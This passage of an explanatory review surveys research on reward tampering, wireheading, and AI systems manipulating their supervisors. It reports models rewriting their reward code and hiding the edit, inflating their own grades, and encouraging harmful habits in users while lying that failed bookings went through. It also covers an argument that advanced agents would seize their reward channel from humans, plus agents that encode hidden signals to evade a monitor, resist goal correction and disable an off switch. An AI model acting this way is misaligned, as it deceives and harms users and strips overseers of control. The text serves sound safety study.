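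Basing reward on beliefs also requires an accurate model of the world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this, but points out that an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

### Learning from reward without faking it

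*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) keeps the reward signal but changes its role. In value reinforcement learning, the agent uses the reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, which gives the true worth of each state of the world. The agent tries to reach states with high utility.

This change is not enough by itself. Suppose a chess program can either reach a neutral position or lose, and it has two theories about the true utility function.

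| Theory | Probability | Neutral position | Losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

If the program loses on purpose and sets its sensor to read 1, only the second theory fits the reading, so the program will be certain that losing is good. This plan has an expected utility of 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position, so the program prefers to lose and fake the evidence. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further constraint, such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent would.

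Their constraint compares two probabilities for each possible reward r in a state s:

- B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will observe r in that state, including the effects of any tampering.
- C(r | s) is the probability that the state is truly worth r, according to the agent's current theories.

The agent may take an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s the action might lead to.

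With the sensor stuck at 1, the program is certain to observe 1 after losing, so B is 1. But C is only 1/3, the probability of the theory that losing is good, so the constraint rules out this plan. Losing with a working sensor is allowed, since B and C are then both 1/3 for a reward of 1 and both 2/3 for a reward of −1. The expected utility of losing this way is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program chooses the neutral position.

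The agent can still learn, but it cannot choose an action on the grounds that it expects the result to favour a particular theory. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look should not make you more confident that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Taping a picture of milk in front of your eyes would break this rule.

The designer doesn't have to list the actions that count as tampering, but the constraint still allows some of them. For example, in the neutral position, where both theories predict a reward of 0, it allows the agent to jam its sensor at 0, though the agent gains nothing by doing so.

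Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states, combining five situations with four sensor behaviors: accurate, inverted, stuck at the lowest reward and stuck at the highest. A standard agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at the highest reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent was allowed to choose only states with an accurate sensor.

The theory covers a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer sequences for later work. It also requires B and C to agree whenever the sensor is accurate, which is hard to guarantee in a large system. They assume that the sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with it, so the constraint does not protect against accidents like the short-circuit in the shower.

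### The message and what it means

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a problem remains even with a perfect objective. They imagine a magic box whose screen shows a number from 0 to 1 measuring how good the world is. A camera films the screen, and a computer passes the number to an agent as its reward.

Everything the agent has seen is consistent with two theories, that its reward is the number on the box or that its reward is the number that reaches the camera. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the box is further from the agent's computations than the camera image is. An agent that maximises the number on the box will improve the world, but one that maximises the number reaching the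 camera has no reason to do so if it can control the camera.

The agent could test the theories by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. Its reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the theory about the box. No similar test can refute the theory about the camera, because the agent always receives whatever number the camera sees. Cohen and colleagues say the agent cannot distinguish the message from its referent, the thing the message is about. An agent that gets a large reward for a good state of the world can always conclude that the good thing was the reward being sent.

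The argument that such an agent would be dangerous has six premises, which Cohen goes through in the interview:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms theories about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would. Cohen thinks it must, if it is to handle new tasks whose goals it has to work out as it goes.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so runs an experiment when the information is worth the cost. Cohen expects this of ordinary progress in AI, but has designed an agent that violates the premise on purpose.
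3. It does not start out regarding the proximal theory as far less likely than the distal one. This probably fails for a chess program, for which "I am rewarded for winning" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on planet Earth.
4. Testing the theories is cheap compared with what is at stake. This can fail for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards.
5. If the agent has a wide enough range of actions, it can probably find some way to take control of its reward and keep it.
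6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker opponents, including humans, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four premises imply that the agent will test its theories and adopt the proximal one. The other two imply that it will seize the reward channel and defend it. The Decoder lists asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans as possible threats to the camera. The agent could always use more energy to reduce a small remaining risk, so it would never finish defending the channel, and people would have to compete with it for the energy they need to grow food.

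A weaker agent might show no sign of this. Cohen doubts that an agent unable to overpower people would try anything that looked bad, because people would switch it off and it would lose future reward. So good behaviour in weaker agents is poor evidence against the argument, which makes the argument hard to test.

Designers could respond to the third premise by teaching the agent the difference. They could hold up the paper themselves and press a button that means "this reward doesn't count". When an interviewer suggested this, Cohen answered that a slightly longer proximal theory would still fit, namely that the reward is the number at the camera except when someone presses the button. He thought many such exceptions might eventually make the proximal theory too complicated for the agent to give it much weight, and he wanted researchers to investigate that possibility.

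### Is reward a signal between partners?

A commenter on the launch announcement of AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation that studies variants of AIXI, makes a more basic objection. People use reward to tell an agent what they want, but the agents in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's paper solve a different problem, in which reward is just a quantity to maximise. On this view, it is no surprise that the agents ignore what people meant the reward to tell them, because nothing in their problem requires reward to carry a message.

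The commenter would start instead from an assistance game, a cooperative game in which a human and an AI system share a reward function that only the human knows. The system does well by working out what the human wants. People know that everything they learn about one another comes through their eyes and ears, yet they still learn what others want, and the commenter asks why the same knowledge should stop a machine from doing so. Cohen and colleagues discuss assistance games in their paper, but the commenter objects that they pair an extremely capable learner with a very crude human signal, and that they rank the learner's theories by a rough analogy with AIXI, which doesn't solve assistance games.

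In the interview, Cohen responds to a related objection, that trained agents may not want reward at all, and his answer applies here too. An agent that has to discover its goal as it works must treat some of its observations as evidence about that goal. If it can interfere with those observations, the same problem arises. Calling the reward a signal in a cooperative game doesn't prevent this, because the agent still relies on the camera.

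But how the agent interprets the signal does matter, as Everitt and colleagues' analysis of direct learning shows. They class a well-known form of assistance game as direct learning. Under their assumptions, such an agent has an incentive only to get better information about the true reward, so a faked message is worthless to it. This supports the commenter, provided the designer specifies how messages relate to wishes, but the usual specification doesn't cover messages that the agent has corrupted.

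The disagreement is largely about what the learner assumes at the start. Cohen accepts that a strong enough initial bias towards the intended theory would produce the intended behaviour, but expects the bias would have to be enormous. The commenter thinks present methods already partly solve the problem. Developers first train a model on a large body of shared data, which may make it easier to predict how the model will generalise, and then reward it over short episodes through a fairly secure channel.

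Work on assistance games is still at an early stage. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version in which the assistant sees only the human's actions.

### Two experiments with language models

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model that had learned milder forms of gaming would go on to edit its own reward function. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. It could earn reward in an early task by echoing a user's political views, and in a later one by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave it a new task that gave it access to the code that calculated its reward.

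The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those, it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. Further training against the early forms of gaming made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. Learning to game simpler tasks can therefore lead a model to tamper with its own reward function, though this happened rarely, and in a 2024 model that the researchers had deliberately taught to game those tasks.

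Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave their models a much easier way to tamper. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

- **Control:** an outside measure of accuracy set the reward.
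- **Honest:** the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's own grade was the reward.

The last two conditions used the same instructions for self-grading, so comparing them shows the effect of paying the model according to its grade.

The effect was largest for summaries, which Africa and Ting scored with ROUGE, a measure of overlap with a reference summary. When Llama's own grade set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The model had learned to give itself high grades and had largely stopped doing the task. Mistral also inflated its grades on arithmetic, but it still reached an accuracy of 0.75.

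Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the model's average self-assigned grade minus its average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it didn't, a drop of about two-fifths. The rest was ordinary overconfidence, since a high grade no longer increased the model's reward. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade set the reward. When it didn't, inflation was close to zero or negative for film reviews and arithmetic, which both have clear right and wrong answers.

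Africa and Ting used the models' own grades as the reward and asked for one after every answer, so these models did not have to discover a delusion box. The study is therefore a good test of what happens when tampering is easy, but it provides little evidence about whether a model would look for a hidden way to tamper. They also warn that separating the grade from the reward may not be enough for more capable models. A model that understood how people use its self-assessments might still inflate them, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it.

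## How can an agent come to manipulate its human supervisor?

A human supervisor is part of the environment an agent acts on, so the agent can influence the supervisor's feedback. This matters most when the agent learns its goal from people while already pursuing it. The supervisor's answers then determine both the goal and how hard it is to achieve, so the agent scores better if it gets the supervisor to give an answer that sets an easier goal.

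### Choosing what to learn

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts whatever the parent says. The child can earn 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor.

Write h for the full history of an agent's actions and observations, and R for a candidate reward function. A learning process assigns each candidate a probability P(R | h) once the history is complete. The agent then chooses its policy to maximise the expected value of

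Σ P(R | h) × R(h),

where the sum runs over all the candidates. The history appears twice. The agent's actions affect how well it does under each reward function, and they also affect which reward function counts.

The test for this problem uses the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by the probabilities the agent expects to end up assigning them. The process is riggable if the agent can shift this average by changing its policy, and unriggable otherwise. An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition, that the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's actions merely reveal. In the career example, whether the process meets these conditions depends on what the child believes about the parents.

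| The child's belief | Learning process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Both parents would reveal the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | The choice of parent can change the answer but not the odds |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks the career by picking the parent |

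The blog post *learning and manipulating learning*, which discusses the paper, illustrates the same distinction with a coin. An agent that only looks at a tossed coin can expect heads half the time, but an agent that turns the coin over can be sure of heads. Everitt and Hutter's fridge example also illustrates this distinction.

A riggable process can lead an agent to do something that is worse under every goal it might have. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whichever career is right.

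| Action | Return if banking is right | Return if medicine is right | Career the child adopts | Return the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

The child asks the mother, because 9 is more than 1. But asking the father is better by 1 for both a banker and a doctor, so a child whose goal was already fixed would have asked him. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice, and that any riggable process would lead to one if its reward functions were suitably relabelled.

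The agent may also avoid learning. Armstrong and colleagues model the career example on a small grid, with money on one square, a stethoscope on another and a penalty of 0.1 per step. In one version, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", but its learning process treats the two careers as equally likely until it asks. So it takes the money without asking, for an expected return of 4.9 by its own calculation. Under the reward function that either parent would have given it, the return is −0.1.

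An agent can manipulate even an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward if its side loses. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the rule anyway, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

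Even an uninfluenceable process may not protect the supervisor, because the goal itself can depend on the supervisor's reactions. A commenter on the blog post imagines a fixed reward function that counts how often the agent's teacher smiles. The agent cannot change this goal, but it has a strong reason to drug the teacher to get more smiles.

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is a version of the counterfactual design. The agent maximises the reward function that people would have chosen if the agent had never been switched on, so its actions can't change that function. This makes the design less flexible. A learning process that people can revise while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking".

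### Language models that learn to please users

Chatbot developers can use ratings from users, such as a thumbs-up, as a reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested where this might lead by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on conversations with other language models playing its users. In each round, the model learned from the conversations that these users rated especially well or badly, and the updated model then held the next round.

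In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to give in to a harmful habit. In another, they asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed with an error they could not see. In the other settings, users wanted political opinions or advice on whether to try something harmful. At first, all the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and violence, and telling users that failed bookings had gone through. It had almost never behaved this way before, and it explored only through random variation in its replies, but small changes in wording that earned slightly better ratings were enough to lead it to this behaviour.

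Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users gameable. Background notes implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give the rest sensible advice. This policy brings in the most approval, because treating everyone alike would lose good ratings from one group or the other. The result did not depend on the notes describing users as gullible.

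Such a model is hard to detect. On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), it scored the same as before the training. When Williams and colleagues let a similar model reason in writing before it replied, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed in data from ordinary safety training. Even when this made up 75 per cent of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful advice, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Second, they had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it made the manipulation subtler. The model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such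 weather.

The users in the experiment were all simulated, and the researchers chose their weaknesses. Williams and colleagues call the model's behaviour "feedback gaming" because it exploited existing flaws in how users gave ratings. The experiment did not show "tampering", their term for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to what a user values.

A milder problem appeared in a real product a few months later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the main reward signal.

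Evidence also suggests that real users reward some of the behaviour that harms them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback from users of Anthropic's Claude and found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a thumbs-up more often than average.

But human ratings do not always favour agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) studied three large collections of human choices between chatbot answers. It measured how much more often people preferred the more validating answer than the less validating one. The gap was 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in the three collections, and it was often largest where the user deserved agreement.

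The gap varied widely with the source of the ratings. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website vote on answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries to study differences in values. A developer can therefore reduce the pressure towards flattery by changing who rates the answers and what raters are asked to judge.

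Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that models can adapt their agreement to the user without further training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This effect is much milder than the targeting that Williams and colleagues produced, but both rely on information about the user.

### How good answers can carry a bias

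A model can skew people's feedback without flattering or deceiving anyone. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains chatbots the same way as the treasure-seeking robot, except that people compare answers to a prompt instead of clips. The chatbot then trains to score well on the reward model, which is the reward function learned from these comparisons.

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) points out that the model being trained writes the answers people choose between, and that a choice shows which answer is better but not why. If the model's best answers also share a bias, people will choose them for their quality, and the reward model may learn to reward the bias too.

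To demonstrate this, Hahm and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to respond to prompts containing the words "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not. In place of human judges, GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by how helpful and harmless they were. The best and worst answers to each prompt formed a pair. Only the best answer mentioned AI in 41 per cent of the pairs, and only the worst did in 0.12 per cent. The pattern was similar with human judges, at 36 and 1.3 per cent.

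When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without the word "AI" higher 79 per cent of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings scored the one with "AI" higher 77 per cent of the time.

Training against this reward model raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Without any further training, generating 16 answers and keeping the highest-scoring one raised the share from 20 to 60 per cent. The same selection method amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and a concern for self-preservation.

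The bias can spread through the reward model alone. Hahm and colleagues used a biased reward model to train two other models whose good answers were no more likely to mention AI than their bad ones. Mentions of AI rose from 10 to 21 per cent in one and from 11 to 15 per cent in the other. The bias can also spread without a biased reward model. Independent reward models with no preference for the word "AI" still favoured answers that mentioned it when they picked the best of several answers from the original model, because those answers were better.

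Whether the bias grows depends on its link to answer quality. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the bias from 11 to 33 per cent even when the biased answers were only slightly better, but did not raise it when the two kinds of answer were equally good.

Hahm and colleagues tested three reward models designed to resist this kind of error. Only two slowed the bias, and both also limited the improvement in the answers.

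| Reward model | Highest share of biased answers | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | Over 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons over five rounds had a similar drawback. By the last round, the bias grew much more slowly, but so did the quality.

Tampering can occur without the model intending to spread the bias or knowing that it is in training. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between bias and quality, and they leave open whether ordinary training ever produces a link strong enough to matter.

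### Asking about a different action

When an agent corrupts its feedback, the inflated score normally arrives just after the action that caused it, so the agent learns to repeat that action. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) break this link between the action and the inflated score.

The supervisor gives each action an approval score that already takes its long-term consequences into account. The agent can therefore aim for the highest score at each step, without adding up future scores. In decoupled approval, the agent independently draws two actions from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

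Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score. It currently does each half the time.

| Action | Average score if the agent asks about what it did | Average score if it asks about an independent action |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Tamper | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

In the last column, the agent tampers half the time whichever action it asks about, so both scores rise by 5 on average. Work still leads by its true margin of 1, so the agent learns to work.

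Uesato and colleagues prove this for any corruption that adds the same amount to the score whichever action the agent asks about. Let δ(k) be the true approval of action k, c the corruption, and π(k) the probability that the policy picks k. A standard learning method, the policy gradient, changes the policy on average by

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)].

Here ∇log π(k) is the change to the policy's settings that makes k more likely. Its average is zero because the probabilities must add up to 1, so the actions cannot all become more likely at once. Since c does not depend on k, its contribution also averages to zero.

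To test the method, the researchers built a 3D world in which an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback, and the agent can push the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent observed differed from the true score by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
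| Ordinary reward, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| True reward that the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval and looking only one step ahead. An agent trained this way tampered when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples, but did not seek them out. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. With the policy gradient, it lowered the tampering rate to that of an agent with incorruptible feedback, which also sometimes disturbed the blocks.

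The penalty failed even though the detector had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent. The new agent learned to evade the detector by moving each block a little at a time.

These results assume an excellent supervisor. The approval scores came from a neural network that had already learned the task from the true reward, and training took roughly 100 million steps. A human supervisor would give far fewer scores and would have to judge actions without seeing their results.

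The assumption about corruption is also hard to meet when the supervisor is a person. It fails if an action raises the score only for questions about that same action. A chatbot might cause this failure by persuading its user that flattery is kind, because the user would then rate flattery more highly but not other replies. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method could still work if such actions are rare enough at each step, but they have not proved it.

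### Rewarding only plans that make sense to the supervisor

An agent might also prepare the ground for manipulation several steps in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method to prevent this, whose name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent in state s chooses the action a that maximises its immediate reward r(s, a) plus the discounted rewards it expects later. A MONA agent maximises

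r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where A(s, a) is the supervisor's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The supervisor makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. An action that secretly sets up a later exploit therefore earns nothing extra, unless it also looks useful to the supervisor.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for its current action.

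In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey the nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and its performance barely changed when the researchers swapped the nationalities.

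In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests. With MONA, it got a lower observed reward but wrote better programs, as measured by separate tests. In the third experiment, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole on a grid. The ordinary agent blocked the camera with a box so that it could score twice, but the MONA agent did not.

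The supervisor's estimate has to be a prediction, not an observed result. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model learned to pass the nationality to the copy through the summary's tone, and the exploit returned.

MONA also gives up some good strategies. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but proved brilliant. A MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no supervisor would have approved of it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose exploits people could still detect and correct.

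MONA also does not stop an exploit that takes only one step, such as a flattering reply. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained gave just one reply per conversation, so looking only one step ahead would not have changed what it learned. One proposal for reducing flattery is to have raters see a simulation of what happens after a user follows the advice, and only then score it. Farquhar and colleagues object that this makes approval depend on outcomes again, which could bring back the multi-step exploits that MONA prevents. They would rather keep approval based on predictions and find other ways to help supervisors judge each action.

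## Would an agent change its own goals or workings to get more reward?

An agent that can rewrite its own program can change what counts as success, so it doesn't need to fool its sensors or its supervisor. Whether it has a reason to make that change depends on how it values the future.

### Three ways to value the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that, with each action, both make a move in the world and choose the goal or policy they will have at the next step. A goal here is a utility function that scores each step from 0 to 1. In the paper's example, an agent whose goal is to win at chess types its moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

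In an invented example, if the agent keeps its goal, it plays well and scores an average of 0.6 per step. If it uses the command, every move looks equally good to it, so it plays carelessly and scores 1 per step by its new goal but only 0.1 by its old one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns from the next step onwards are ten times these figures.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Assumes its later moves will come from | Return if it keeps its goal | Return if it changes its goal |
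|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Either policy, with the same result | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The policy it will have then | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal because doing so gives it the maximum score of 10. Afterwards it might care only about surviving to keep collecting that score, or it might not care whether anyone switches it off.

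The ignorant agent calculates as if it would go on playing well after the change. It therefore rates making the change and not making it as equally good, and may ruin itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues expect this flaw in agents designed using the dualistic model, which assumes that an agent's actions can never affect the agent itself.

The realistic agent refuses the change because it foresees that its future self would play badly by the standard of its current goal.

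The proof that realistic agents are safe in this sense works one step at a time. The agent assigns a nonzero probability to every possible observation. If a candidate policy would respond to even one of them with a move that is worse by the agent's current goal, adopting that policy lowers the expected return, so an optimal agent won't adopt it. Any policy it does adopt must choose equally good moves, including its choice of successor, and the same argument applies to each later successor. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster. Bill Hibbard had already proved, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement. The later proof also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

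### What the proof assumes

The proof lets the agent make any change to itself at any time, which strengthens the result. The more restrictive assumptions are that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that its observations and utility can depend on its actions but not directly on its program. The guarantee also covers only situations the agent reaches, so a new policy might contain terrible responses to events that never occur.

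A stable goal also doesn't prevent other kinds of tampering. Everitt and colleagues point out that the realistic chess agent might still alter the chess program so that it reports wins. If the agent's current goal is a high observed reward, it can walk through door C without changing that goal.

The agent must also choose the best action every time. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed what can happen if it sometimes accepts an option whose return is up to ε below the best. Because the agent discounts the future, a change that does great harm later can look almost free now. At a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 1 that lies 44 steps ahead lowers the present return by less than 0.01. In the worst case, the value lost from step t onwards is

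min(ε / γ^(t − 1), 1 / (1 − γ)),

where the second term is the most that the agent could lose. With ε at 0.01, the loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 1 by step 45 and the full 10 by step 67. A more patient agent declines more slowly. At a discount factor of 0.99, losing everything takes more than 900 steps.

Other imperfections don't compound like this. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is slightly wrong, it keeps choosing successors that serve the same slightly wrong goal. With an error of 0.01, the worst-case loss stays at 0.2 however long the agent runs. Tětek and colleagues prove similar results for errors in the agent's beliefs and its discount factor. The exponential decline they describe is a worst case in which nobody corrects the agent. It shows that the 2016 guarantee is fragile, but it doesn't predict how a typical agent would behave.

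### Why a stable goal resists correction

A realistic agent treats a correction from its designers like any other change of goal. Suppose the designers of the chess agent want it to let beginners win more often, and the corrected agent would score only 0.2 per step by the old goal. By that goal, the correction cuts its return from 6 to 2, so the agent would give up almost 4 units of return to prevent it. This is also why the rock-collecting agent in the earlier grid avoided the user who would have corrected it. The same reasoning could lead an agent to avoid experiences that it expects to change its goals.

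Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers let the utility function change as the agent learns what they want, a realistic agent has a reason to make itself stop learning. They also point out that the agent may stop itself from exploring, because it estimates that random moves usually lower its return. In the four-door example, an agent in room A that wrongly believes the other rooms are worthless would choose to delete the random steps that might have taken it to room B, locking itself into room A.

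An ignorant agent has no reason to resist correction, because it doesn't take the effects of the correction into account. In the earlier grid, the design that accepted the user's correction works this way. But an ignorant agent also can't foresee damage to itself.

### Whisky and gold

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test for this weakness. An agent on a small grid loses 1 point per step and gets 50 points for reaching a piece of gold, which ends the episode. On the way, it can gain 5 points by drinking whisky. Before drinking, it moves at random on 20 per cent of its steps. Afterwards, its exploration rate rises to 90 per cent, so it takes far longer to reach the gold. If the delay is more than five steps, the agent loses more points than it gained from the whisky. The agent can see whether it has drunk the whisky, and the observed reward is exactly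 what the designers want it to maximise.

The researchers compared two ways of learning. After an action brings reward r and leads to state s′, a learner moves its estimate of that action's value towards a target:

- **Q-learning:** r + γ × the highest estimate for any action in s′
- **Sarsa:** r + γ × the estimate for the action it takes next in s′

Q-learning is "off-policy", which means it estimates the value of the best policy even while the agent follows another. Its estimate for drinking the whisky therefore assumes that the agent will walk straight to the gold afterwards. Sarsa is "on-policy", which means it estimates the value of what the agent actually does, including staggering after the drink. Rainbow, a successor to the deep Q-network, drank the whisky when it used the Q-learning rule and earned less reward as a result. With the Sarsa rule, it learned to avoid the whisky.

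In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) found that an on-policy learner's robustness to harmful changes in itself depends on how it defines "the action it takes next" when something alters its actions. "Virtual" Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, and "empirical" Sarsa uses the action that actually occurs. Although the earlier result seemed to show that on-policy learners are robust and off-policy learners are not, virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still drinks the whisky.

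They ran these learners on a smaller version of the grid, where the drunken moves tended to lead away from the gold. They also added an evolution strategy, which compares whole policies by the total reward they earn. In a second test, the agent had to pass a point on the way to its goal where a supervisor might stop it with an off switch. The agent could prevent this by first taking a detour to press a button that disabled the switch.

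| Learner | What it assumes about later actions | Drinks the whisky? | Disables the off switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | They will be the best available | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | They will follow its own policy | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | They will be the ones that really occur | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | Nothing; it counts the total reward | No | Yes |

No learner passed both tests. The ones that accounted for changes to their actions avoided the whisky but also evaded the supervisor. The realistic and ignorant agents showed the same trade-off, but these are ordinary learning algorithms that do not explicitly represent their own goals.

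In a third test, an agent could do a task in simulation or in reality. Honest work earned 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and cheating always earned 1 point more. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first simulated its policy. If the simulated agent cheated, the supervisor aborted the real task, with a penalty of 3 points. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa cheated everywhere, so the supervisor kept catching them. Empirical Sarsa stayed in simulation and cheated there. The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, which was to work honestly in simulation and cheat in reality. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably the best choices here despite their low rewards, because their cheating in simulation lets the supervisor see that the reward function is flawed.

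A designer who can tell harmful changes from legitimate ones may be able to get both behaviours right. If the learner records the move it intended and treats the stagger as the environment's response to that move, even Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. The supervisor's interruptions can still count as changes to the action, which Q-learning ignores. This works only when the change depends on the agent's choice in its current state, so it would not work for a supervisor who inspects the whole policy, as in the third test.

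### Language models and the whisky

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of these grids to four language models, without training them on the task. In *Whisky and Gold*, the average scores were:

| Model | Average reward |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 44.2 |

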